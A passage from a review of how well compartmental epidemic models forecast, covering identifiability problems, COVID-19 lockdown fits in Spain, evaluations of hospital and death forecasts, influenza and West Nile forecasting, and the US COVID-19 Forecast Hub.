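where γ is the rate at which active cases recover or die. The fraction multiplying β is the share of susceptible people still in circulation, which falls from 1 towards p/(p + q). If β × p/(p + q) is smaller than γ, active cases reach a peak and decline. If it is larger, the lockdown only slows the epidemic, which goes on growing until immunity stops it. The curve bends downwards at first either way, so a bend is not evidence that the lockdown is strong enough.

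Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official counts up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after Spain closed its schools and universities. The model fitted past data well, but the lockdown produced a peak in only 26% of the futures compatible with those data. In the other 74%, it only slowed the spread. One end of the 95% band levelled off, while the other kept growing exponentially. Active cases in fact peaked around 18 April.

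A single wave cannot show whether the 26% probability was right. Events with that probability should happen about one time in four, and conditions also changed when Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have helped bring about the peak. It is more telling that a month of data had ruled out so few outcomes.

Comparing two sets of parameters shows why. Both have β = 0.425 and γ = 0.021 per day, and they differ only in the confinement rates. Set A has the rates that Castro and colleagues used in a simulated test. Set B has slightly different rates, chosen to give nearly the same rise.

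| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of entering confinement, q (per day) | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Rate of leaving confinement, p (per day) | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Share of susceptible people in circulation on 29 March | 36% | 35% |
| The same share in the long run | 10% | 1.7% |
| Active cases after 2 weeks, as a multiple of 29 March | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| After 4 weeks | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| After 8 weeks | 16.5 | 4.5 |
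| Outcome | Keeps growing, by about 2% a day | Peaks in early May |

If both epidemics have the same number of active cases on 11 March, they stay within 3% of each other until 29 March, a difference far too small for official counts to detect. Two weeks later the gap is still modest, but after eight weeks one epidemic is almost four times the size of the other. The outcome depends on how many people will still be in circulation after months of lockdown, and the first 18 days contain very little information about that.

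(The values also show how loosely a fitted parameter can correspond to biology. A γ of 0.021 means that a case stays active for 48 days on average, and β/γ gives an R0 of 20. Castro and colleagues call such parameters "effective", meaning that they make the curve come out right and need not match anything one could measure in a patient.)

When Castro and colleagues fitted each Spanish region separately, the range of forecasts was widest in the regions closest to the threshold between slowing the epidemic and stopping it. Several other regions had almost no chance of a peak under the first lockdown. A fit made before the peak can therefore show fairly conclusively whether the epidemic will grow or shrink if R will end up well above or well below 1.

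Fits that included the peak had narrower uncertainty bands, but the observed counts still moved away from the central forecast after about two weeks. Castro and colleagues defined the end of the epidemic as the day when active cases fall below 1,000. A fit to data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, left that date uncertain by about three months. The range centred on the end of October, by which time Spain was in its second wave.

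Castro and colleagues tested whether poor data caused the wide range of forecasts by simulating an epidemic with the parameters of Set A and fitting the model to its rising phase. The simulated counts were complete and had no noise, but the forecasts still varied widely. They gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would control the epidemic, although with those parameters it could not. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

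If the counts contain no error and the equations are right, only one set of parameters should reproduce them exactly. The fitting method, however, assumes that the counts contain errors of some unknown size, so alternatives like Set B remain possible. The test therefore suggests that very small errors are enough to leave the epidemic's future course uncertain, but it does not prove that the course would be uncertain with perfect data. This distinction makes little practical difference to health authorities, because real counts contain errors.

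Knowing the parameters exactly would not remove all the uncertainty either. Rojas-Venegas and colleagues simulated an infection with an R0 of 6 that leaves no immunity, starting from one case among 1,000 people. The standard deterministic equations predicted that about 40% of the population would be infected on day 15, but the stochastic version still gave a substantial probability that almost nobody would be.

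Castro and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can give only the probabilities of different outcomes, and only for a short time ahead.

### Practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the noisy, incomplete data available determine it closely enough to be useful. Many epidemic models have parameters that are structurally but not practically identifiable, such as the confinement rates in the Spanish example.

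The plain SIR model has the same problem. In simulated fits, Melikechi and colleagues determined β − γ far better than R0. To explain this, they compared the effects of all changes of a given size in β and γ. For roughly the first 80% of the time to the peak, the epidemic's course changes least when the same amount is added to both parameters, which leaves β − γ unchanged.

An epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 has an R0 of 3, and one with β = 0.28 and γ = 0.14 has an R0 of 2, but both grow by 0.14 per day at first. The first takes 17.3 days to go from 1% to 10% of the population infected, and the second takes 17.5. If nothing changes, their new infections peak within about a day of each other, and the peak is only 18% higher when R0 is 3. The first epidemic eventually infects 94% of the population and the second infects 80%.

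The difference matters much more if conditions change. Suppose a lockdown halves β early in the rise. With an R0 of 3, the epidemic keeps growing at 0.035 per day and is 2.7 times as large after four weeks, but with an R0 of 2 it stops growing. A modeller who has only the case counts from the rise cannot say which will happen, and so cannot tell a government whether the lockdown will be enough.

Melikechi and colleagues also calculated how often a statistical test would detect a wrong R0. In their example, they run the test 60 days into the epidemic, about halfway to the peak, with every infection reported. Half the time, the test would fail to reject an R0 of 3 when the true value was about 6.7 or about 2.2. Mistaking 6.7 for 3 would underestimate total infections shortly after the peak by more than 5% of the population, and mistaking 2.2 for 3 would overestimate them by nearly 10%.

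They call these conditions fairly generous, but their formula sets the noise at 20% of the number of people currently infectious, which with these parameters is almost as large as the day's new infections. If the noise were 20% of new infections instead, the range for R0 would narrow from 2.2–6.7 to about 2.8–3.3. Clean daily counts can therefore give a fairly precise estimate of R0 if transmission and reporting stay constant for two months, which they rarely do.

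An unknown reporting rate makes R0 even harder to estimate from early data. Melikechi and colleagues fitted the SIR model to New York City's confirmed cases from the first two weeks of March 2020, repeating the fit with assumed detection rates from 1% to 25% of infections. The estimate of β − γ stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 per day, but the estimate of R0 ranged from 1.03 to 3.58. Under constant conditions, an R0 of 1.03 means that about 6% of the population would eventually be infected, while an R0 of 3.58 means about 97% would be.

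Some of these estimates are implausible. At a reporting rate of 1%, for example, the fitted γ implies that people are infectious for a little over an hour. Melikechi and colleagues point out that information other than case counts, such as an independent estimate of the infectious period, can rule out such values.

In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) fitted SIR and SEIR models to longer and longer stretches of simulated epidemics, with 500 noisy versions of each. When they estimated all three SEIR rates together, the upper end of the 95% interval for the incubation or recovery rate was often at least ten times the lower end. This ratio fell below ten only when the data included later phases of the epidemic, and it reached 1.26 or less near the end, when there was little left to forecast.

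Karami and colleagues similarly found that, in a simpler growth curve, data from before the peak poorly determined the final size of an epidemic. With noisy counts, the estimate could become less certain just as the epidemic began to slow, but it improved sharply once the data extended past the peak. Some intervals from short, noisy stretches of data were both narrow and wrong, so a narrow interval for a parameter does not prove that the data have determined it.

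Unidentifiable parameters can also hide a large part of the epidemic. In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2020) fitted a nine-compartment model, which included undetected infections with and without symptoms, to Italy's counts of people isolating at home, in hospital, recovered and dead. They fitted it twice, with a different permitted range of parameter values each time, and the two fits matched the data equally well. One fit had practically no undetected carriers without symptoms at any time, while the other had 25,343 at the peak. The choice of fit would therefore determine whether testing people without symptoms looked almost pointless or quite valuable.

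These two descriptions of the same outbreak are not forecasts, so they show a danger to forecasts more than an actual failure. Gallo and colleagues also found settings in a simpler model where the data determined the parameters poorly but the estimates of the unobserved compartments were still nearly right. A poorly determined parameter harms a forecast only if the forecast quantity depends on it.

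Using more kinds of data helps in estimating a model's parameters. Gallo and colleagues prove that, by their measure, observing one more compartment or fixing one parameter from outside knowledge never makes a model less identifiable. In the simulations by Karami and colleagues, adding counts of people currently infectious and recovered to the count of new cases substantially improved the estimates of the SEIR rates. Surveys of random samples of the population can supply such counts, but few places have these surveys early in an outbreak.

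### Forecasts one and two weeks ahead in simulated outbreaks

A forecast one or two weeks ahead depends far more on β − γ than on β and γ separately, so poor identifiability should harm it less. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) offer a way to check this in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They simulated 324 outbreaks with Covasim, which models individual people and their contacts, by combining 81 disease profiles with four mobility patterns (constant, seasonal, lockdowns, and the pattern recorded in one Swedish region during the pandemic). Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days later. Béchade and colleagues then ran the same models on 2020 COVID-19 data for Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States.

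The table gives the average percentage error for some of the models, leaving out each model's worst 5% of forecasts. The baseline predicts that the average of the past seven days will persist.

| Model | Simulated, 7 days | Simulated, 14 days | Real, 7 days | Real, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| SEIR with mobility data | 21% | 41% | 21% | 44% |
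| SIR with a hospital compartment (best version on real data) | 37% | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| Vector autoregression | 31% | 110% | 22% | 44% |

In the simulated outbreaks, the SEIR model's error was less than half the baseline's at both lead times. It roughly doubled from one week to two, as one would expect from a constant error in the estimated growth rate. Errors grew similarly in most of the other compartmental models, by factors of 1.5 to 2.1. The vector autoregression, which predicts hospital numbers, cases and mobility from their own recent values, had an error 3.5 times as large at two weeks as at one. It still had the best average rank on the WIS at both lead times, so its large percentage error probably comes from a minority of very bad forecasts.

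Knowing the recovery rates in advance improved the forecasts only slightly. Béchade and colleagues ran one version of the hospital model with both recovery rates fixed at the simulator's standard values and another that had to estimate them. The two-week error was 50% with fixed rates and 54% with estimated rates. This fits the idea that identifiability is a small problem at these lead times. However, both models were much simpler than the program that generated the data, which may have reduced their accuracy more than the unknown rates did.

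The stage of the outbreak mattered more. The SEIR model with mobility data had the best average rank on the WIS for two-week forecasts when R was below 0.5, but seven other models outranked it when R was between 1.2 and 3. Forecasters could also partly judge which forecasts to trust by how closely the 14 models agreed. The error of the median forecast tended to be small when they agreed, but could be small or large when they disagreed (the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.51).

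On the real data, most of the advantage over the baseline disappeared. At one week, 15 of the 19 other models and ensembles had a smaller percentage error than the baseline. At two weeks, only the median ensemble (27% error) and one version of the hospital model (31%) did. Five countries in a single year are a small sample, but these results differ greatly from those on the simulations.

The baseline did much better on real data, with a two-week error of 38% compared with 100% in the simulations, because hospital numbers in the five countries changed more slowly. One likely reason is that people and governments reacted to the epidemic, whereas mobility in the simulated outbreaks followed a fixed pattern however full the hospitals became. A model that extrapolates growth does well when nobody reacts but tends to overshoot when people do. Forecasts for the simulated outbreaks also used complete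 data without reporting delays.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from 24 AI language models with those from a plain SIR model. The language models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, received a report on the first 20 days of four simulated epidemics and forecast how many more people would be infected by days 40 and 60. Only seven, mostly among the most capable, beat the SIR forecast calculated from the same report.

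That test favoured the SIR forecast because the report gave the disease parameters and the rules of the simulated world stayed the same after day 20. In real epidemics, the conditions that affect spread change. A simulation includes such changes only if its designers thought of them. It can therefore show that a method fails even under stable conditions, but a good score is weak evidence that the method would work in a year like 2020. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data up to 29 March, one day before non-essential businesses closed, so the case counts could not reflect the closure's effect.

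## Track records of single models

If a team publishes a dated copy of every forecast it makes during an epidemic, anyone can later check how its errors grew with lead time. Few teams did this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 models for *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* but could score only seven, mostly because the other teams had not published dated copies of their forecasts.

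### Deaths up to twelve weeks ahead

Friedman and colleagues compared seven models' forecasts of total deaths, by country and by US state, with the totals that authorities later reported. Five of the models were versions of SEIR. For forecasts from October 2020, the median error across models was 1.0% at one week and 26.9% at twelve weeks. At twelve weeks, the models' median errors ranged from 23.7% for SIKJalpha, from the University of Southern California, to 36.4% for Delphi, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

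An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2020), scored forecasts from July 2020. The median error rose from 1.8% at one week to 24.6% at twelve, but the error of Imperial College London's model reached 98.8%. That model mostly predicted too many deaths. Its standard scenario assumed that people's movements and official restrictions would not change.

Friedman and colleagues call the models' performance surprisingly good because every October model had a median error below 15% at six weeks. They shifted each forecast to match the official death total on its release date, so it could be wrong only about later deaths. But they divided the error by all deaths since the pandemic began. Dividing by only the deaths after the release date would make the percentage errors much larger.

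If a country has had 10,000 deaths and has 400 more every week, the total after twelve weeks is 14,800. An error of 26.9% in that total is about 4,000 deaths, or 83% of the 4,800 deaths the forecaster was trying to predict. A forecast of no further deaths would have been off by 32%, not much worse than the models.

Errors can also cancel out in running totals. A forecast that puts a wave four weeks too early may still give nearly the right total by week twelve, but a hospital that relied on it would have sent its extra staff home just as the patients arrived.

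Expressing the error as a percentage of total deaths also exaggerates how fast it grows. In the example, an error of 1.0% of the total after one week is 104 deaths, or 26% of that week's 400. Between one week and twelve, the error as a percentage of new deaths roughly triples, while the published percentage rises 27-fold.

The median error in peak timing was 8 days for forecasts issued one week before deaths peaked, 20 days at six weeks and 29 days at eight. The predicted peaks tended to be about a week too early. These lead times are measured back from the actual peak, whose date nobody knew when the forecasts came out. The figures exclude places that had no peak.

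Friedman and most of the other evaluators worked at or with the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose own model came second at twelve weeks. Their code and data are public. In the US hub's independent evaluation, the institute's SEIR model beat the flat baseline, but its prediction intervals were much too narrow.

### Hospital patients in Austin and in France

The University of Texas COVID-19 Modeling Consortium forecast hospital demand in the Austin area, and two groups have evaluated its forecasts. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022, at lead times of 1 to 20 days.

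Their description of the model is confusing because they introduce it as a curve-fitting method, like one the consortium used for deaths, but also describe a transmission rate estimated from two summary measures of mobile-phone data. The SEIR model in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) estimates transmission that way. It also forecast hospital and intensive-care patients in Austin, so it almost certainly produced these forecasts.

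The table gives the average error (forecast minus outcome), calculated from the regressions by Sudhakar and colleagues. They called the numbers "rising" when the average daily change over the previous 14 days was positive.

| | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations, falling | +20 | +21 | +25 | +43 |
| Hospitalizations, rising | +29 | +39 | +63 | +169 |
| Intensive-care patients, falling | +12 | +11 | +11 | +15 |
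| Intensive-care patients, rising | +17 | +22 | +30 | +74 |

The forecasts were too high in every case, and much more so during surges. An average excess of 74 intensive-care patients is large for an area with an estimated capacity of 200. But the forecasts were already 20 to 29 hospital patients too high after one day, when a wrong growth rate would have had little effect. The model may have started from too high a level, or hospitals may have revised their counts afterwards. Fox and colleagues report that hospitals occasionally revised their admissions counts.

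Whether numbers were rising or falling explained only 12% of the variation in the 20-day hospital errors and 18% in the intensive-care errors, although Sudhakar and colleagues call it shocking that the errors were so predictable. They also treat the forecasts as independent in their significance tests, but the consortium issued one every two or three days on average, so successive 20-day forecasts mostly cover the same days.

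The Texas team's own evaluation covers March 2020 to February 2021. Fox and colleagues report that their 95% intervals contained 92.9% of daily hospital counts at one week, 89.5% at two weeks and 87.9% at three. For intensive care, the figures were 89.7%, 88.1% and 87.0%. The decline is mild, probably because the model lets transmission keep drifting during the forecast. Only the one-week hospital figure is within five percentage points of 95%. Some of these forecasts must have been made retrospectively, because the team only started giving projections to the city's task force in April 2020.

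Fox and colleagues also found that their forecasts ran too high, particularly at the peaks, but the two groups interpret this error differently. Fox and colleagues suggest that the forecasts were too high partly because people responded to them. As hospitals filled, city leaders tightened the rules and publicised the pessimistic forecasts, and the largest errors came soon after Austin moved to its strictest alert stage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it without knowing what would have happened if Austin had ignored the forecasts.

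Sudhakar and colleagues instead blame the assumption that people within each group mix evenly, and they extend their conclusion to all compartmental models. Their data cannot support a conclusion that broad, because they studied one model in one city and did not compare it with any other method. Fox and colleagues compared their SEIR model with a random walk and a standard time-series model, and over the whole period its central forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other two. Both statistical models did well in quiet periods but missed rapid growth and decline. The SEIR model was the most accurate during surges, when even a forecast that is much too high can be better than one that expects no surge.

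The forecasts may also have been good enough for one decision. They suggested that Austin might run out of intensive-care beds but not general beds. The city opened an overflow site on 9 January 2021, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked at 190 three days later.

A French model did less well against simple alternatives, although its target was similar. In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France*, Massey, Boennec and colleagues (2024) scored their model's original weekly forecasts of critical-care occupancy from January to December 2021. They compared the model with three statistical baselines, including one that repeats the last observed value, in 14 areas. Two weeks ahead, the model's median error was clearly smaller than that of the repeated value in only 4 areas. In 5 areas, it was clearly larger than that of a combination of two standard time-series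 models.

At four weeks, the French model clearly beat a baseline in 10 of the 42 comparisons, and a baseline clearly beat it in none. This is modest evidence that the model became more useful relative to the baselines as the lead time grew, because chance alone would produce a few such wins at a 90% confidence level and the areas went through the same national waves.

### Ways of extending the transmission rate

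A model fitted with a changing transmission rate needs a rule for projecting that rate forward. In *Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves*, Albani, Albani and colleagues (2022) varied only this rule in an SEIR-type model. They fitted the model to reported infections in New York City, Chicago, British Columbia and the state of São Paulo, and made a new forecast for each day up to the end of 2021.

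The simplest rule holds transmission at the average of its last five daily values. Another fits a straight line to the last ten values and extends it. A third fits a set of waves (a Fourier series) to the last 30 days and repeats them. The mean-reverting rule lets transmission vary at random but pulls it back towards a typical level. Albani and colleagues also tried adding noise to the waves, which made little difference. The table gives the lowest and highest median errors among the four places.

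| Rule | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent average | 7–8% | 23–28% | 44–66% | 60–84% |
| Straight line | 7–10% | 22–34% | 36–69% | 50–88% |
| Repeating waves | 10–23% | 19–49% | 33–76% | 46–91% |
| Mean-reverting | 5–6% | 23–33% | 51–62% | 74–82% |

These percentages are more informative than those for cumulative deaths, because Albani and colleagues divided each error by only the infections reported during the forecast period. A forecast of no infections would have an error of 100%, so the 90-day forecasts were of very little use.

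With the recent average, the median error grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3 between 15 and 30 days ahead. The error would be expected to double if the estimated growth rate were wrong by a constant amount, and to grow by a factor of 2.8 if the growth rate drifted freely. The observed increase is closer to doubling, but percentage errors are a rough guide here because an underestimate can never exceed 100%.

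Overestimates have no such limit, and the median error does not show how large some of them were. For 90-day forecasts in New York, the middle 70% of errors ran from 33% to 523% with the mean-reverting rule and from 23% to 215% with the recent average.

The repeating waves matched past transmission closely but gave the worst forecasts in three of the four places at 10 and 30 days, probably because they reproduced noise. In São Paulo they gave the best forecasts at 30 days and beyond. No rule was best everywhere, and the other rules rarely did much better than the plain average.

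The mean-reverting rule had a median 45-day error of 39% in New York. Albani and colleagues conclude that it effectively predicted the size of four waves there over 45 days, including the Omicron wave, but they chose the four starting dates after seeing when the waves had begun. The last forecast ended on 13 December 2021, when the city's Omicron wave was only beginning.

### Ebola in Sierra Leone

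Funk and colleagues published weekly forecasts during the Ebola epidemic and later examined those for the Western Area of Sierra Leone. They tested whether outcomes fell evenly across the forecasts' probabilities, rather than measuring coverage. If the probabilities are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. A low p-value is evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

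They ran this test on 16 methods of forecasting from the same fitted model. The best method kept transmission constant and left out random variation. The method they had used for the forecasts published during the epidemic also kept transmission constant but included random variation.

| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value, best variant | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| p-value, published variant | 0.02 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
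| Error of central forecast, best variant (weekly cases) | 42 | 65 | 93 |
| The same error, assuming no change | 47 | 61 | 71 |

At four weeks, all 16 variants had p-values below 0.01 in the calibration test. Funk and colleagues conclude that the best variant was well calibrated for one or two weeks, but they had only 24 forecasts to test at one week and 23 at two, so a moderately high p-value is weak evidence of good calibration. The evidence of poor calibration at four weeks is more convincing because it was clear even with so few forecasts.

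At one week ahead, the best variant's central forecast was slightly better than assuming no change, but from two weeks on it was worse. On a score that also accounts for uncertainty, much like the WIS, the best variant and the no-change forecast were close at two weeks (50 and 48), but the best variant was clearly worse at three weeks (81 and 60).

The forecasts also became more biased as lead time grew. On average, the best variant put about 56% of its probability above the actual count at one week and about 72% at five weeks. Funk and colleagues report this as overestimation of 12% and 44%, but those figures are the difference between the probability above the count and the probability below it, not the percentage of excess cases predicted. The bias arose because transmission fell almost steadily from August 2014 to February 2015. Each new fit followed the decline, but the forecasts assumed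 that transmission would fall no further.

### Influenza peaks and West Nile virus

Influenza forecasts have the longest lead times. In 2012, Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck combined an SIRS model, in which recovered people lose their immunity and become susceptible again, with a filter from weather forecasting. *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast* explains that the filter used current influenza data to produce 250 sets of starting values, and the model ran a forecast from each.

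Shaman and Karspeck made retrospective weekly forecasts for New York City's winters from 2003–04 to 2008–09. UCAR, the consortium that manages Karspeck's research centre, announced in *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques* that the method could predict the timing of the peak more than seven weeks ahead. Reliability varied among forecasts made that early, but the forecasters could judge how much confidence to have in each one by how closely its 250 runs agreed.

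The team then ran the method in real time for 108 US cities. *Real-time influenza forecasts during the 2012-2013 season* reports reliable forecasts of peak timing up to nine weeks ahead, but typical performance was more modest. Akst, in *Reliable Flu Forecaster*, puts accuracy at about 63% two to four weeks before the peak and says the nine-week forecasts were only sometimes accurate.

*Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* reports that forecasts that the peak had passed were also often wrong that season. Shaman's team partly attributed the errors to intense media attention, which can lead people to search online and see doctors whether or not more of them have influenza. A hospital that believed such a forecast might have reduced its staff while case numbers were still rising.

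The height of a peak is harder to predict than its date. In *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries*, Kramer and Shaman (2019) found that in temperate countries more than half of the retrospective forecasts had the timing right four weeks before the predicted peak. Forecasts of the peak's intensity did not reach that accuracy until two weeks before.

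West Nile virus, which mosquitoes pass between birds and occasionally to people, also returns each year. Oshinubi, Covington and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, forecast it one and two weeks ahead in Maricopa County, Arizona, using 15 years of data. They compared four versions of a compartmental model: one with both birds and weather, one with only birds, one with only weather, and one with neither. All four fitted the past data equally well but produced very different forecasts.

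For the number of mosquitoes, only the versions with weather beat a baseline drawn from historical data. One-week forecasts were consistently better than two-week forecasts. For the share of mosquitoes carrying the virus, the full model roughly matched the baseline at one week, with a logarithm of relative WIS of 0.016, where 0 means equal. At two weeks it was clearly worse, at 0.35. If these are natural logarithms, its error relative to the baseline was about 40% higher at two weeks than at one.

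Results were best for human cases. Three of the four versions beat the baseline in every year at both lead times, and the fourth did so in 28 of the 30 combinations of year and lead time. Including birds and weather made little difference here. Oshinubi and colleagues think human behaviour and reporting weaken the effect of weather on case counts.

### Why seasonal epidemics allow longer lead times

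Part of the advantage comes from influenza peaking at a similar time each year. Suppose past peaks had an average date in early February and a standard deviation of three weeks. A forecaster who named the average week every year would be within one week of the peak about 38% of the time, and could make that forecast in July. An accuracy of 63% a few weeks ahead improves on this, but the improvement would be much larger for an epidemic that could peak in any month.

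Modellers can also use past seasons to estimate roughly how fast the infection spreads and how many people are likely to be immune. For a new disease, they have to allow a wider range of values. In *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, Yang and Shaman (2023) explain that this wider range harms long forecasts because some model runs produce a large outbreak too early, leaving too few susceptible people for the later outbreak that actually happens. New variants can also restore susceptibility at any time, and several may arrive within six months.

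Comparisons within the same disease support this explanation. Kramer and Shaman found that influenza forecasts were significantly less accurate in tropical and subtropical countries than in temperate ones. In *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong*, Yang, Cowling and colleagues (2015) point out that influenza can break out in these warmer regions at any time of year. Differences in surveillance may also explain some of the difference in accuracy. Yang, Cowling and colleagues still report that they could forecast the timing and size of peaks for 44 irregular epidemics in Hong Kong, so a regular season helps but is not essential.

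COVID-19 forecasts were less accurate because forecasters did not know whether the disease was seasonal. Among the October 2020 forecasts that Friedman and colleagues scored, the median six-week error was 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where deaths rose sharply that winter. Many models did not include seasonality and forecast level or falling deaths. In July, the largest errors were in Sub-Saharan Africa (24.7%) and Latin America and the Caribbean (21.6%).

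Yang and Shaman made six-month forecasts for ten US states with and without a seasonal pattern based on temperature and humidity. Including the pattern improved forecasts for the winter half of the year in all ten states. It made forecasts for the rest of the year worse overall, mainly during the summers when new variants were spreading.

They also narrowed the range of the model's runs slightly during each forecast and allowed for small effects of future variants. With all three changes, the share of central forecasts that fell within 25% of the observed count, or within one week of the observed peak, more than doubled for cases and rose by 87% for deaths. These gains are relative to their own basic method, so they do not show that six-month forecasts were accurate.

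A regular season makes a disease easier to forecast accurately, but it also makes the baseline harder to beat. In two West Nile forecasting challenges run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams predicted each county's total of severe cases for the year. Oshinubi and colleagues note that simple forecasts based on past years repeatedly did better than more complex models. When a model forecasts a seasonal disease accurately far ahead, the regularity of the season may therefore explain more of that accuracy than the model does.

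### Selection and hindsight

Most of these track records come from the teams that built the models, and difficult periods are often missing. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* leaves out the pandemic seasons of 2008–09 and 2009–10 because its authors designed their methods for ordinary outbreaks. Massey and colleagues stopped their evaluation on the date of the first detected Omicron case in France. Yang and Shaman have no retrospective forecasts from September to November 2021, the last months before Omicron spread in the United States. Each choice is reasonable, but health departments also need forecasts in the months when a new variant arrives.

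Choosing a model after the results are known also makes it look better than it is. Suppose 20 models are equally good, but luck typically moves each one's error up or down by 10% in a given season. The best of them will have an error about 19% below average. If only its team publishes an evaluation, readers will expect an accuracy that the model is unlikely to repeat.

The same thing happens when a team tries several settings and keeps the best. Albani and colleagues chose the length and number of their repeating waves after testing different values, though that rule still produced poor forecasts. Yang and Shaman chose their narrowing factor using the same forecasts on which they reported the improvement. They also made one real-time forecast with the finished method, in October 2022, and describe it as generally accurate. One winter is a short test, but they could not have adjusted the method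 to fit it.

Retrospective forecasters often have better data too. Albani and colleagues used databases that health authorities had corrected over time, while a forecaster working in April 2020 had only the first reports. Real-time forecasts avoid this problem, but the model behind them may keep changing. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation used three different methods between March and the end of May 2020, starting with a statistical curve that had no compartments. Its early errors are therefore poor evidence about its later SEIR model.

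Funk and colleagues acknowledge these problems openly. To save storage space, they kept the full forecasts only for Western Area, so they could not check whether their forecasts for other districts were better or worse. They also chose their best variant afterwards. But the ranking of the variants hardly changed from very early in the epidemic, so by scoring their forecasts each week they could have replaced the poorly calibrated variant while people were still using it.

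## Death forecasts in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, one to twenty weeks ahead

The organisers of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored every model against the same death counts. They also chose the period, places and measure, which teams choose for themselves when they evaluate their own forecasts. Cramer and colleagues analysed 79 weeks of the Hub's forecasts, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. These predicted weekly deaths in 55 places: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the whole country.

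The evaluation included 28 models, including the hub's own flat baseline and ensemble. To qualify, a team had to submit complete forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, for at least 25 places, in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. More than 90 groups contributed to the hub at some point, so the results describe the teams that kept submitting, which may have been better than the rest.

The record has two small flaws. Teams submitted or corrected about 6% of the forecasts more than a day late, each time stating that they had only fixed errors in their code and had used no newer data. The evaluators were also not entirely neutral, because Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory runs the hub, co-wrote the paper on MechBayes, one of the best models in the comparison. But the forecasts, death counts and scoring code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

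### Accuracy over the whole period

The ensemble did best, with a relative weighted interval score of 0.61, or 39% less error than the flat baseline. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, and its 50% intervals contained 53%. Of the 26 other models, 17 beat the baseline, three of them by only 1% or 2%.

Every model's 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes. Only the ensemble, UMass-MechBayes and UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM came within five percentage points of that level, and the intervals of three other models contained fewer than half of outcomes.

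The compartmental models alone covered almost the whole range from good to bad:

| Compartmental model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| CU-select (Columbia University) | 0.92 | 72% | 43% |
| CovidAnalytics-DELPHI | 0.99 | 82% | 46% |
| JHUAPL-Bucky (Johns Hopkins) | 1.05 | 63% | 29% |
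| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

A health department can infer very little about a model's accuracy from the fact that it is compartmental. The teams used similar equations but different data, fitting methods and assumptions about the future. In seven of the 28 models, for example, the teams explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

UCLA-SuEIR's central forecasts had an average error 21% larger than the baseline's, so it would have done badly even with wider intervals. Covid19Sim-Simulator's central forecasts had 15% less error than the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained only 34% of outcomes. Its WIS was 2% worse than the baseline's, and it would probably have beaten the baseline with wider intervals.

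Good coverage did not guarantee a good score either. The intervals of epiforecasts-ensemble1 had almost the same coverage as the baseline's (87% and 46%), yet its relative WIS was 3.17. A minority of very large misses probably caused this, since coverage measures how often outcomes fall outside an interval, not how far. The average WIS was higher than the median for all models but one, which is also a sign of occasional very bad forecasts.

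The hub's ensemble performed well mainly because it rarely forecast poorly. For a given place, week and lead time, it ranked first less often than any other model. But it was the only model that ranked in the better half more than 75% of the time, and the only one that beat the baseline in every location. At first the organisers averaged the teams' forecasts at each quantile. In late July 2020 they switched to the median, which a single extreme forecast can barely change. They also tried more complex combinations, which were modestly more accurate but less consistent.

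Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared ways of combining the hub's forecasts, using data up to January 2022. For new weekly deaths, taking the median of the forecasts was about 7% more accurate than taking the mean. Most models in the early weeks were SEIR models, and other types became more common later. For every method except the median, combining only the compartmental models gave better forecasts than combining all of them. One possible reason is that the other types produced more extreme forecasts, which have little effect on the median.

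### Absolute error and skill from one week to four

Forecasts were much less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but the models' advantage over the baseline was larger at four weeks. The table gives the average WIS per state and week.

| | 1 week | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model at that lead time | 24.9 | 39.9 |
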